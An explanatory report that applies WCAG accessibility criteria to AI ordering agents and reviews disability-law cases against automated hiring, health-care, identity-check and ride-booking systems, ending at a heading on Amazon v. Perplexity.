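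## What do the technical standards test in an AI assistant, and what do they miss?

WCAG has no criteria specific to AI agents, but several of its general criteria apply to an agent in a chat window. They test whether a customer can notice what the agent has done, answer its questions in time and catch a mistake before paying, but not whether the agent understood her or gave her a correct answer.

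Suppose a supermarket puts an ordering agent in a chat window on its website. A blind customer with a screen reader types "my usual order, but with oat milk". The agent finds her last order, changes the milk, suggests a substitute for something out of stock, asks her to sign in, and charges her card.

Six WCAG criteria matter most here, but the law doesn't always require all of them. Section 508 includes the four that date from WCAG 2.0. The Title II rule for state and local governments includes the criterion on status messages, which was added in WCAG 2.1, but not the one on signing in, which was added in 2.2. The new version of EN 301 549 uses WCAG 2.2 and includes both. If the agent is an app, W3C's *Guidance on Applying WCAG 2.2 to Non-Web Information and Communications Technologies (WCAG2ICT)* (2023) explains how to apply the criteria to software outside the web, but it sets no requirements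 of its own.

### Noticing what the agent has done

Criterion 4.1.3 covers status messages, which are notices about a wait, progress, an error or the result of an action. The page's code must let a screen reader announce them without moving the customer away from what she is doing. If the chat window shows "Searching" and then "Oat milk added, 23 items in basket", her screen reader must be able to announce both, so an agent that changes only the text on the screen fails.

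It is less clear whether the criterion covers the agent's longer replies. According to W3C's *Understanding SC 4.1.3 Status Messages (Level AA)*, the line "18 results returned" is a status message, but the list of search results is not. By the same reasoning, the page must let a screen reader announce "your order is placed", but perhaps not a comparison of five brands of oat milk. A developer could comply by announcing that a reply has arrived and leaving the customer to find it.

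The criterion entitles blind customers to the same updates as everyone else. It applies only to messages that the page displays, and W3C explains that it isn't meant to force designers to create new ones. An agent therefore passes if it works for three minutes without displaying anything, but fails if it shows sighted customers a "busy" icon that a screen reader can't announce.

### Time limits and moving text

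Suppose the agent asks whether soya milk is an acceptable substitute, and decides for itself if the customer doesn't answer within 60 seconds. This is a time limit under criterion 2.2.1. W3C's *Understanding SC 2.2.1 Timing Adjustable (Level A)* defines a time limit as any process that happens after a set time without the user starting it, including the end of a period for answering a question. The definition also covers an agent that says it will place the order in 30 seconds unless the customer cancels.

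The supermarket can comply by letting the customer turn the limit off in advance or lengthen it to at least ten times the default, here ten minutes. It can instead warn her before time runs out and give her at least 20 seconds to extend the limit with a simple action, such as pressing the space bar, as long as she can do this at least ten times.

Real-time events such as auctions are exempt, as are time limits that are essential to the activity. In one W3C example, a ticket site may hold seats for only two minutes because tickets can sell out quickly. But W3C also describes a similar site that lets customers extend the two minutes. If a supermarket cited the first example to defend a short hold on a delivery slot, a customer could cite the second in reply.

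If the chat window has a voice mode that treats a one-second pause as the end of a request, a customer who stutters could argue that this is also a time limit and that she must be able to lengthen it to ten seconds. The definition seems broad enough to cover this, but the argument is untested, and W3C's examples all involve reading, typing or pressing something.

Text that appears a few words at a time can distract people with attention deficits and cause problems for screen readers. Criterion 2.2.2 requires a way to pause, stop or hide moving or automatically updating content, but only if it starts automatically and appears alongside other content. In W3C's *Understanding SC 2.2.2 Pause, Stop, Hide (Level A)*, "automatically" broadly means that the movement doesn't result directly from a deliberate user action, such as pressing a button. The agent's reply starts because the customer pressed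 "Send", so the criterion probably doesn't cover it. The criterion does cover special offers that scroll beside the conversation for more than five seconds, and new suggestions that an agent posts every minute without being asked.

### Unexpected changes and signing in

Under criterion 3.2.2, changing a setting must not cause a "change of context" unless the page has warned the user. A change of context is a major change that could disorient someone who can't see the whole page at once, such as opening a new window or moving the keyboard focus (the point on the page where typing takes effect). If the customer selects a delivery time from a menu and the agent immediately jumps to the payment page, the agent fails the criterion unless it told her this would happen.

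Pressing "Send" doesn't count as changing a setting, so an agent that answers a message by opening three browser tabs passes. A stricter criterion, 3.2.5, allows only changes of context that the user requests or can turn off, but it is Level AAA, and the laws generally require only Level AA.

Under criterion 3.3.8, no step in signing in may depend on remembering, copying out or solving something, unless the site offers another method or some help. A password field passes if a password manager can fill it in, and a one-time code passes if the user can paste it. W3C's *Understanding SC 3.3.8 Accessible Authentication (Minimum) (Level AA)* shows a code form with six separate boxes, where pasting the whole code fills only the first. A site that forces people to type out the code fails. A CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, also fails if people must type out distorted letters and the only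 alternative is to type out an audio version. Level AA allows a CAPTCHA in which people pick out the photographs that contain cars.

Criterion 3.3.8 applies only when people sign in to an existing account. Silktide, an accessibility software company, reports that organisations routinely make people complete a CAPTCHA before they can use a chatbot. If no sign-in is involved, 3.3.8 doesn't cover that CAPTCHA, although another criterion requires CAPTCHAs to be available in more than one sensory form. An agent could also pass 3.3.8 by asking the customer to paste her password into the chat, which would be a serious security risk.

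### Approving the order

Criterion 3.3.4 comes closest to governing what an agent does. It covers web pages that cause "legal commitments or financial transactions for the user", and pages that change or delete data the user controls. OpenA11y's *Prevent errors*, a rule for accessibility testers, gives online shopping as an example. At least one of three safeguards must be in place:

- **Reversible:** the user can undo the submission.
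- **Checked:** the page checks the data the user entered for errors and gives her a chance to correct them.
- **Confirmed:** the user can review, confirm and correct the information before finalising it.

Government Digital Service's *3.3.4 Error Prevention (Legal, Financial, Data) (AA)* accepts an extra page, an alert or a status message as the review step. In the supermarket's chat window, the agent could list the items and the total, ask whether to go ahead, and wait for an answer. If it charged the card immediately and refused to cancel or correct the order, it would fail. Labelling the buttons properly would not correct this, because the fault would be in the agent's conduct.

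However, the criterion is weaker than a rule that an agent must ask before it pays. The supermarket needs to provide only one of the safeguards, so an agent that orders without asking passes if the customer can cancel afterwards. The "checked" option is even weaker, because if she types "2 cartons" and the agent orders 20, a check of what she typed will find no error.

The criterion also omits some serious actions. It applies when an agent deletes files or calendar entries, but not when an agent sends a private message to the wrong person, unless the message creates a legal commitment or changes stored data.

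### When the agent submits the form

WCAG was written on the assumption that a person would fill in a form and press the button. Criterion 3.3.4 may still apply when an agent does this, because its main clause covers pages that cause a transaction "for the user" and doesn't specify who submits the order. W3C's *Understanding Success Criterion 3.3.4 [Error Prevention (Legal, Financial, Data)]* (2007) includes a marked-up early draft in which "forms" was replaced with "Web pages" and the words "for the user" were added. The change wasn't made with AI agents in mind, but the new wording suits them better, because the customer has to pay regardless of who pressed the button.

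The main argument against applying the criterion is that it exists to prevent users' own mistakes. NYU's *Definition for WCAG 2.0 success criterion 3.3.4* describes the criterion's aim as helping disabled people avoid serious consequences from a mistake "when performing an action that cannot be reversed". A developer could argue that the agent, not the user, performed the action and made the mistake. This argument is weak for the supermarket's own agent, because the customer gives her instructions and incurs the charge on the same page.

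It is stronger for an independent agent that shops on the supermarket's website for her. The supermarket may provide an accessible review page, but the agent clicks through it in a fraction of a second. The supermarket still passes because the page was available, even though no person read it. Whether the agent's own chat window must provide another review depends on whether that window "causes" the transaction. It arguably does, since her instruction there starts the purchase, but the supermarket's page completes it.

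An agent that reorders groceries overnight is harder still to audit, because the customer may have no page open. The agent could ask for approval in the evening or order only from shops that allow cancellation. Either would satisfy the purpose of 3.3.4, but if the agent did neither, an auditor would struggle to find a page to fail.

### Tests of real assistants

Few researchers have tested AI assistants with screen readers in detail. In *A Preliminary Evaluation of Generative AI Tools for Blind Users* (Leporini, Buzzi and Della Penna, 2025), three blind and two sighted accessibility experts inspected ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini and Perplexity. The blind experts had each used screen readers for more than 20 years. Working independently, each expert wrote a prompt, read the answer and asked a follow-up question, then found an earlier answer and copied it for use in a document.

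All four sites scored above 90 percent on Lighthouse, an automated checker. A second checker, WAVE, found form fields without labels on every site except Gemini's. The experts could reach all the controls from a keyboard and judged the tools generally usable, but the tools differed considerably during conversations.

| Assistant | While it generates an answer | When the answer is ready | Copying an answer |
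|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Screen reader announces progress | Screen reader reads it automatically | Button doesn't identify the answer |
| Copilot | No announcement | Screen reader reads it automatically | Button doesn't identify the answer |
| Gemini | Screen reader announces progress | User hears that Gemini has responded, then must find the answer | Button is inside a menu |
| Perplexity | Occasional announcement | User must find the answer | Button doesn't identify the answer |

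In all four, going back to reread an answer took many keyboard commands. This is tiring in an ordinary conversation. It is more serious when an agent is waiting for approval, because a customer who wants to check the price again may give up and approve. WCAG sets no limit on the number of commands.

Leporini and colleagues call their results exploratory. They didn't time the tasks or test ordinary users, who would probably struggle more than the experts did. All four products have also changed since the study. Leporini and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Adnin and Das, who interviewed 19 blind and visually impaired people. Those users described similar problems, including unlabelled buttons and poor keyboard navigation.

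The commentary *Designing AI for Real Users* (Puri and Dixon, 2026) discusses AI on shopping websites. It describes a persistent fault in Copilot on Windows, where screen readers announced only part of a response and the speech didn't match the visible chat. It also warns that shops mark products as "recommended" or "limited time" with badges and colours that assistive technology often can't detect, so a blind customer may not know why an agent has put one brand of oat milk first. The paper has no sample or tests of its own, so it can't show how common these problems are.

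Most of these faults already violate WCAG, which requires labels on controls and text alternatives for meaningful images. Puri and Dixon attribute them more to commercial priorities than to technical limits. Companies buy AI tools from suppliers under contracts that rarely require accessibility, and install them unchanged.

### Failures that pass every criterion

W3C's *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.2* (2021) acknowledges that it doesn't address every need of disabled users. These gaps matter more for an agent than for an ordinary web page because the agent has to interpret what people mean and then act on it.

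WCAG has no criterion for how accurately software must recognise speech. Speech recognition tends to make more mistakes with stuttered or slurred speech, so the supermarket's agent might transcribe "no nuts" as "nuts" and add them to the basket. A keyboard alternative is little help to someone who chose to speak because typing is painful. The customer might catch the error at the review step in 3.3.4, but they would have to notice one wrong item in a list of 23.

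If the supermarket's page shows a carton of oat milk and the image's hidden text description reads "soya milk", the page fails WCAG, because a text alternative must serve the same purpose as the image. But suppose a blind customer photographs a carton at home and asks the agent whether it contains nuts. The agent answers in ordinary text, which her screen reader can read. If the answer is wrong, it doesn't violate any WCAG criterion, and she can't check it by looking at the carton.

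WCAG also allows answers that are patronising or based on stereotypes. If a customer mentions that he uses a wheelchair, the agent might recommend ready meals and ask whether his carer approves of the order. An accessibility auditor would have no reason to fail this response if the text had excellent contrast and properly coded headings, but a court might see it as unequal treatment under an anti-discrimination law.

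Long or inconsistent answers can also be a barrier. Silktide argues that a contradictory reply may lead someone with an anxiety disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder to check the same thing repeatedly, though it offers no data on how often this happens. WCAG's criterion on reading level applies only at AAA, the strictest level, and no criterion requires an assistant to answer the same question consistently.

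Agents that operate a computer directly can also disrupt a screen reader, because both may depend on the same keyboard focus. If the agent moves the focus to the supermarket's checkout while the customer is writing an email, her next keystroke may go to the wrong window. An auditor who tested the agent's chat window and the supermarket's page separately could pass both without finding this problem.

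The Section 508 standards and EN 301 549 go further than WCAG by forbidding software to disrupt a device's accessibility features. But version 3.2.1 of EN 301 549 makes an exception when the user requests the disruption, and a developer might argue that anyone who tells an agent to take over the computer has requested it. An agent could be designed to avoid such disruption by working through the screen reader. Leporini and colleagues describe a system, built by Ghosh and others in 2024, that takes spoken commands and carries out the corresponding screen reader actions on buttons, menus and text boxes.

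### Output that changes every time

An auditor can expect a test result for an ordinary web page to hold until someone edits the page. An agent's answers vary, so one may pass and the next fail. WCAG sets no acceptable error rate, and content conforms only if it satisfies every criterion at the chosen level.

Silktide points out that automated scanners usually check a page when it loads, before the chatbot has written anything. A tester could instead enter many prompts and scan each reply, so this is partly a problem with how people use scanners. But rare failures take many replies to find. If one reply in a hundred is inaccessible and the failures are independent, the chance of finding no fault in 50 replies is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 60 percent. A tester would need about 300 replies for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. If the rate were one in a thousand, the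 tester would need about 3,000 replies after every change of model.

Developers can avoid some of this by separating what the model writes from how the page displays it. The model could supply product names and prices as data, and ordinary code could put them into a table that always has the correct headings. An auditor could then test that code once. This method can guarantee that an answer is structured correctly, but not that it is accurate, clear or respectful.

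For those qualities, testing with groups of users may be more informative than a checklist. Puri and Dixon suggest borrowing measures from research on AI fairness, such as whether disabled and non-disabled people complete the same task equally often. A supermarket could ask both groups to order the same basket and compare how many received the right goods. This would catch speech recognition errors and conflicts with screen readers that WCAG misses, but it would be expensive because it requires representative users and not just stored prompts. Puri and Dixon add that disabilities are hard to sort into fixed groups, and an average for "disabled users" could hide a complete failure for people with one kind of speech impairment.

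### What WCAG 3 proposes

W3C is working on a successor, WCAG 3, that would address some of these gaps. The draft that W3C (2026) published on 10 September has three types of provision. Core requirements are mandatory for conformance, and supplemental requirements are optional improvements. Assertions are public statements that an organisation has followed a particular practice, such as testing with disabled users. They are also optional, although the working group hasn't decided whether they could become mandatory.

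Several provisions bear directly on AI agents:

| Draft provision | Type | Possible effect on an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Users can review and correct information before submission, unless it is saved automatically or reversible | Core | Similar to 3.3.4 |
| Choices with financial, legal, privacy or security consequences come with an explanation of the risks and benefits | Core | The agent explains what approval will lead to |
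| Keyboard focus moves only as a result of user interaction, with some exceptions | Core | Limits interference with screen readers |
| Users can extend or disable time limits | Supplemental | Weaker than 2.2.1, which is level A today |
| The organisation has tested voice input with generated speech | Assertion | Helps people who use speech devices |
| The organisation has reviewed algorithms, data or results for disadvantage to disabled people | Assertion | Could cover stereotyped answers |
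| AI training uses representative and unbiased information about disability | Assertion | Concerns how the developer builds the model |

The draft therefore covers more of an agent's behaviour than WCAG 2 does, but its provisions on algorithms and training data are all optional. Assertions suit variable output better than a pass-or-fail test of each page, because they concern how an organisation works. But an organisation can follow the practices it asserts and still have a poor product. For the speech test, the draft recommends recording accuracy rates in internal documents, but doesn't require the organisation to publish them. A developer could truthfully assert that it had tested its agent with generated speech even if the agent misunderstood half of it.

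Another problem with the assertion on training data is that it calls for disability-related information that is "proportional to the general population". If only a few people in a million have a particular speech impairment, a proportional data set will contain very few recordings of their speech, and the model may never learn to recognize it. Developers would probably need to include more recordings of rare impairments than a proportional data set would contain.

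The core requirements also don't specify how they apply when software acts for someone. The editors are still trying to clarify whether "submission" happens when a user presses a button or when a server receives the information. The difference could be important for an agent, since its user may never press anything. If a customer asks an agent to buy groceries and the agent moves the keyboard focus ten minutes later, it is also unclear whether that movement results from "user interaction".

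W3C is also considering tiers for reporting progress. The first would cover physical harm and serious financial, medical, legal, privacy or security risks, and the third would equal full conformance. Higher tiers would include supplemental requirements and assertions. A government could require large companies to meet a higher tier, which would be one way to make the provisions on algorithms binding without changing the definition of conformance.

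None of this will help a customer soon. The draft needs several more years of work, and AbilityNet's *WCAG 3.0 overview and update 2026* gives 2028 as the earliest likely date for a final version. According to W3C's *WCAG 3 Introduction*, WCAG 2 will remain current for several years after that. Legislators and regulators would also have to adopt the new version.

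## Has disability law been used against the conduct of automated systems?

Disabled people and regulators have used disability law to challenge automated systems' decisions, mainly in hiring, but most of their cases are unfinished. No American court appears to have found after a trial that an AI system's decisions violated the ADA. In the clearest ruling, India's Supreme Court ordered changes to identity checks that customers could pass only by blinking.

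### Hiring tests that screen people out

Title I of the ADA forbids employers from using selection criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out an individual with a disability" unless the criteria are job-related and consistent with business necessity. A separate provision covers tests given to people whose disability affects their senses, hands or speech. Employers must choose and run these tests so that the results reflect the skill being tested and not the impairment, unless the test is meant to measure the impaired ability.

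These requirements apply to how an agent behaves. If an AI agent interviews applicants by phone and gives slow speakers lower marks, the employer may have to justify the scoring even if every applicant could use the agent. The employer might be able to do so for an auctioneer, whose job requires fast speech, but probably not for an accountant.

A plaintiff who challenges a neutral test as racially discriminatory normally needs evidence of how it affects a group. But the ADA's reference to "an individual" seems to let a single applicant sue by showing that the test excluded her because of her disability. This helps because disabilities vary so much that an average for all disabled applicants may reveal little.

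The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title I, applied these rules to hiring software in guidance from May 2022. One example was a chatbot that rejects anyone who mentions a long gap in employment. If the gap was for medical treatment, the chatbot might have screened the applicant out because of a disability. The EEOC added that an employer could be liable even if another company designed the tool.

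Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, reports that the EEOC removed its AI guidance from its website on 27 January 2025. Chang cites a 2023 document on race and sex discrimination, but the 2022 document on disability appears to have been removed at the same time. The removal didn't change the law, because the guidance never bound the courts and the ADA's text is the same. But it left employers without the clearest official explanation of how the ADA applies to hiring software.

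An April 2025 executive order also directed federal agencies to give low priority to "disparate impact" cases, which concern neutral practices that harm one group more than others. Individuals can still bring such cases, and the most important one was already under way when the order was issued.

### Workday as the employer's agent

In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, rather than the employers using its software, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, had applied for more than 100 jobs through the software, and every application failed. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied.

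Workday replied that it was only a software supplier. Federal employment discrimination laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, meaning a person or company that acts for it. The dispute was therefore over whether Workday itself, not its software, was an agent.

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted Mobley's theory in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She held that a company can be liable as an agent if employers have handed it a function they traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or a program does the work. She compared Workday to a benefits administrator that an appeals court had held liable for using tables that gave men higher pensions. She reasoned that, under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer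 an automated system instead of doing the calculations itself.

She also asked Workday about a hypothetical supplier that secretly programs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using the tool wouldn't know, so they would have no intent to discriminate. Unless the supplier could be liable as an agent, it seemed nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

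Lin also limited who counts as an agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and discard the older ones, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because its product takes no part in choosing whom to hire. Neither is an email provider that delivers rejections. She dismissed the claim that Workday was an "employment agency" because Mobley had found the vacancies himself. She also dismissed the claims of intentional race and age discrimination. The disparate-impact claims survived, including the one on disability.

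The court ruled only that Mobley's allegations, if true, would make Workday an agent. The EEOC had supported his theory in a brief that the law firm Seyfarth calls "novel" in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

Chang argues that the theory doesn't depend on the EEOC because courts can take the meaning of "agent" from common law. That seems right, since Lin relied on the statute's text and earlier cases. Chang also points out that since October 2025, California's employment regulations have defined an agent to include someone who performs an employer's function through an automated system. But Chang overstates the support for the theory by treating Lin, the regulators and Mobley's lawyers as three independent sources, since California finalised its wording after Lin's order and Mobley's lawyers are arguing for their client.

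An AI agent developer's liability would depend on how much of the decision the employer hands over. An agent that reads applications, conducts interviews and rejects most candidates before a recruiter sees them fits Lin's reasoning well. An assistant that corrects the spelling in a job advert is closer to the spreadsheet. Tools that only recommend candidates fall between the two, and Chang would ask whether recruiters exercise real judgement or almost always accept the recommendation. If an employer downloads an open model and runs it independently, Chang would hold the employer liable and not the model's publisher, because the employer never delegated anything to the publisher.

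The case is harder when a recruiter asks a general-purpose assistant to pick the best five of 200 CVs. The assistant chooses the candidates, but its developer may not know that anyone uses it for hiring. No court seems to have decided whether an employer can delegate a function to a company that hasn't knowingly taken it on.

### The disability claims against Workday

News coverage of *Mobley* often focuses on the age claims because they have advanced furthest. The disability claims are separate and have a different history.

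Mobley alleges that Workday's personality tests and other assessments are likely to reveal mental health conditions, and that people with anxiety or depression tend to score worse on them. A second plaintiff, Jill Hughes, is a cancer survivor with asthma. HR Dive (2026) reports that Lin dismissed her disability claim in March because the complaint had "no factual allegations" about how the software discriminated against people with physical disabilities. Lin allowed her to try again.

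In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Bussing doubted that a screening tool could tell from an application that someone had cancer or asthma, but predicted that many more plaintiffs would allege that AI had acted on facts they never disclosed. Hughes's lawyers made a similar claim in an amended complaint. They alleged that the software could detect interruptions in employment, medical leave and patterns that suggest treatment and recovery, which are common signs of illness. The claim resembles the EEOC's chatbot example from 2022.

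On 22 June 2026, Lin let the amended claim proceed. She rejected Workday's argument that the new allegations went beyond what she had allowed Hughes to add (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). She did not decide whether the software infers illness, or whether doing so would break the ADA. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) describes the ruling as a refusal to dismiss the claim about "proxy indicators", which makes it sound broader than it was.

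| Ground | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Disability | Mobley's and Hughes's claims are pending under the ADA; Workday opposes a class action |
| Age | More than 15,000 people have joined a provisional group action; Workday wants the court to break it up |
| Race | The claim for Black applicants is pending; Lin dismissed a claim for an Asian American applicant because the plaintiffs lacked permission to add it |
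| Sex | The claim is pending; Workday opposes a class action |

The group action in the table dates from May 2025, when the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* let other older applicants join the age claim. The group action does not include the disability claims. According to Maatman and colleagues, the claims under California law concern sex, race and age, so the disability claims rest on the ADA alone. In July 2026 Lin refused to let Workday appeal a ruling on the age claim early.

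The plaintiffs asked for class certification on 14 September 2026, and the hearing is set for 9 March 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's reply, filed on 10 November. Workday argues that each employer decides whether to enable the disputed features and which applicants to reject. It also argues that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't.

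Most job applications end in rejection, so a rejection alone is weak evidence that hiring software was at fault. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) cites the plaintiffs' figures that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's software in 2024 and employers made about 27 million offers, or roughly one for every 13 applications. A plaintiff needs to know whether the employer used the tool, what score it gave and what the recruiter did next. Comparing outcomes between groups is even harder in a disability case, because many applicants never disclose that they are disabled.

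### A deaf applicant and an automated interview

The complaint filed with the EEOC and the Colorado Civil Rights Division against the financial software company Intuit and its supplier HireVue concerns one applicant for one job. Public Justice (2025), one of the groups that filed it, announced the complaint in March 2025.

The applicant, identified as D.K. in the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), is a Deaf Indigenous woman who speaks with a deaf accent. She had worked for Intuit for several tax seasons, earned a bonus each year and helped lead a team of about 400. In 2024 she applied for promotion, and Intuit told her to complete a video interview on HireVue's platform. She asked for captions typed by a person because she knew the platform didn't subtitle everything. Intuit allegedly failed to provide them. It turned her down and sent her feedback that included advice to "practice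 active listening".

The complaint makes two points about disability. The missing captions are an interface problem and also a failure to provide a reasonable accommodation, the employment law equivalent of a reasonable modification. The scoring is a behavioural problem. HireVue's platform can transcribe an applicant's speech, interpret the transcript with a language model and score the result. If the transcription is poor, as it often is for deaf speakers, the system scores words the applicant never said. Better captions would help D.K. understand the questions but would not improve the transcription of her answers.

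According to the complaint, software that checked whether Intuit employees followed a script had earlier misheard D.K. and given her low marks, and Intuit responded by taking her off the phones. If true, this would help show that Intuit knew about the risk, but it wouldn't prove that HireVue's system made the same mistake. The complaint mostly alleges that HireVue's platform was "likely" to misjudge her, and doesn't include a faulty transcript or a score. HireVue has said publicly that Intuit did not use its AI-based assessment for this interview. If correct, that would largely defeat the claim about scoring, but not the one about captions.

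The complaint also alleges race discrimination under a different law, on the ground that speech recognition works less well for speakers of Indigenous dialects. Neither agency appears to have published an outcome on either claim, so the case sets no precedent. The ADA's provision on tests still fits it closely, because an interview agent that can't follow an applicant's speech is probably measuring the impairment rather than the skill being tested.

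### Decision tools in health care

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination, including disability discrimination, in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 HHS added a regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, specifically on "patient care decision support tools", which support clinical decisions and may or may not be automated. Examples include a paper flowchart for rationing ventilators and an AI agent that reads patients' messages and decides who needs to see a doctor first.

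The regulation contains three duties:

- The organisation must not discriminate through its use of a tool.
- It must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs measuring disability, race, colour, national origin, sex or age.
- For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The first requirement has applied since July 2024 and the other two since May 2025. All three bind hospitals, clinics and insurers that take federal money, but not a developer that only sells to them.

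The regulation doesn't define "reasonable efforts", but HHS's commentary lists what the agency might consider: the organisation's size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer had disclosed about possible discrimination, and whether the organisation had a process for evaluating its tools. A large hospital that customised a triage agent and never asked the developer how it handled disability would have a weak defence. A small clinic would have a better one if it used the same agent unaltered and followed up complaints, though neither would have to prove that the agent was free of bias.

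The second duty suits older software better than language models. A traditional risk calculator has a fixed list of inputs, and a hospital can check whether disability is among them. A language model may read the entire medical record, including a passing remark that the patient uses a wheelchair. That remark may or may not count as an input that "measures" disability. Either way, the general ban on discrimination would apply if, for example, the agent ranked wheelchair users lower on the assumption that they had a poor quality of life.

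HHS excluded administrative tasks such as billing and scheduling from the regulation. An agent that only finds a free appointment is therefore probably not covered, though the older disability laws still apply to it. But an agent that gives earlier appointments to patients it ranks as more urgent is making a clinical decision.

It is doubtful that anyone enforces the regulation, since HHS had apparently announced no cases under it by the end of 2025. The regulation was still in force for disability at that time, although a court had blocked gender identity provisions of the wider 2024 rule. A hospital may still want to keep records of its checks, because a patient who sues over a discriminatory decision is likely to ask for them.

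### Identity checks that require blinking

Pragya Prasun, who survived an acid attack, tried to open an account at an Indian bank in 2023. The bank's identity check required her to blink to show that a live person was on camera, but her injuries left her unable to. She and other survivors petitioned the Supreme Court of India, which heard their case together with a petition from Amar Jain, a blind lawyer who had faced similar barriers.

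In *Pragya Prasun v. Union of India* (2025), the court held that digital access is part of the right to life under Article 21 of India's constitution, and it also relied on the country's 2016 disability rights statute. Several of its 20 directions to the government and financial regulators concern how an identity check behaves as well as how people operate it. The Reserve Bank of India had to issue guidance on alternatives to blinking as proof that a live person is present. Regulated companies had to test their systems with disabled users and commission regular accessibility audits.

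The most important direction for AI agents requires that a designated official be able to review and override a rejection when an accessibility problem causes an automated identity check to fail. This is stricter than requiring that customers be able to reach a person, since a call centre worker who can't change the result is of little use. The Reserve Bank amended its rules in August 2025 so that these checks may not exclude people with disabilities.

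The judgment is not binding outside India, and its constitutional reasoning would not transfer easily to the United States, where the constitution mainly restrains governments rather than private banks. A similar American claim could instead rely on Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act. Under Title III, a bank that lets customers verify their identity only by blinking is in much the same position as a shop that accepts only a driver's licence as identification.

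### Human drivers and software agents

The largest pending ADA case over a platform's conduct is about human drivers rather than software. The Justice Department sued Uber under Title III on 11 September 2025. It alleges that drivers routinely refused passengers with guide dogs or folding wheelchairs, and that passengers faced illegal cleaning fees and surcharges, according to the National Federation of the Blind's *United States Department of Justice Sues Uber for $125 Million*. Uber offered a $15 credit to one man who missed a flight after several refusals and drove for 16 hours in a hired car.

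The Department wants $125 million from Uber for people who reported discrimination, along with civil penalties and a court order. Uber disputes the allegations, and no court appears to have ruled on them. The Department also sued Lyft, Uber's main American competitor, in November 2026.

Uber has long described itself as a technology company that connects passengers with independent drivers, which raises the question of when a platform is responsible for a driver's refusal to carry a passenger. In 2021 an arbitrator rejected Uber's argument that it was not responsible for its drivers and awarded a blind passenger, Lisa Irving, $1.1 million, but arbitration awards don't bind courts. The Justice Department's complaint relies on Uber's own conduct as well as its drivers' conduct. According to the National Federation of the Blind, it accuses Uber of inadequate training and monitoring, of letting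 drivers continue after flagrant violations, and of limiting credits for passengers who complained repeatedly.

A company would find it harder to distance itself from its own software than from a driver. When a driver refuses a guide dog against Uber's written policy, Uber can blame the driver. If a taxi company's AI booking agent cancels rides whenever a passenger mentions a guide dog, the company has no independent person to blame, because it chose and deployed the agent. The company could still call the cancellation an unforeseeable error, which might affect the remedy, but Title III doesn't generally require proof of intent.

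An earlier case against Uber is closer to this example. In 2021 the Justice Department sued over waiting fees, which the app charged automatically once a car had waited for two minutes. Passengers who needed longer to fold a wheelchair or reach the car paid more. Uber settled in 2022, agreeing to pay more than $2 million and to waive the fees for passengers who certify that they need extra time because of a disability. No court ruled on the merits, but the Department treated the automatic charge as Uber's own policy and did not have to blame any driver.

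The drivers' cases may matter most for marketplaces where many developers offer their agents to the public. Like Uber with its drivers, the marketplace's owner doesn't control everything an agent does, but it can set conditions, investigate complaints and remove offending agents. If the Department succeeds, disabled customers could argue that the owner must act when it learns that an agent repeatedly turns them away. They would still have to show that Title III covers the marketplace, which is uncertain for a business with no physical premises.

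The argument is also limited when an agent acts for a consumer. If the agent books her an Uber and the driver then refuses her guide dog, the agent's developer has not refused anyone. The developer might have its own duty if the agent left out her note about the dog or accepted a cancellation fee without challenging it, but the Uber case does not establish one.

### Which behavioural duties have legal support

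| Behavioural duty | Legal source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier whose software rejects applicants for employers must not discriminate | ADA Title I, *Mobley* | Decided by one trial court, on the allegations only |
| Hiring software must not mark applicants down for signs of illness, such as gaps in employment | ADA Title I, *Mobley* | Pending |
| An automated interview must not score a deaf applicant on words it misheard | ADA Title I, HireVue complaint | Pending, with no published outcome |
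| Health providers must look for and reduce discrimination by clinical tools | Section 1557 regulation | Written into law, but apparently unenforced |
| An identity check must accept an alternative to blinking, and an official must be able to override a failed check | *Pragya Prasun* | Decided, in India only |
| A transport platform must act against drivers who repeatedly refuse disabled passengers | ADA Title III, Uber suit | Pending |
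| A marketplace must act against AI agents that repeatedly turn disabled customers away | By analogy with the Uber suit | Only argued |

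## May a business block an AI agent that a disabled customer relies on?

No court appears to have decided this question. In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for an AI company in a dispute over shopping agents on Amazon, but it applied computer-misuse law and left shops free to restrict agents through their terms of service. A disabled customer could argue that the ADA requires an exception to such a restriction. The argument is strongest when the customer has no other workable way to shop.

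### Agents as assistive technology

Some AI agents work from a screenshot of the page, so they can often operate a button that a screen reader can't identify. If an unlabelled button shows a shopping basket, such an agent can recognise the basket and press the button. An agent that navigates by the accessibility tree would have the same problem as the screen reader.

Agents may also help on websites that already meet accessibility standards. Suppose a man who can't use his hands controls his computer with a single switch. His supermarket's website works with the switch, but he has to step through the controls one at a time, and his weekly order takes two hours. An agent could fill the basket from a one-sentence request, so he would only have to check and approve the order.

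There is little evidence yet from disabled people about how well agents do this. The interviews by Adnin and Das suggest that an agent may replace one barrier with another, because AI tools can have unlabelled buttons of their own. A plaintiff would need to show what a particular agent does for him rather than rely on general claims about AI and disability.

### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

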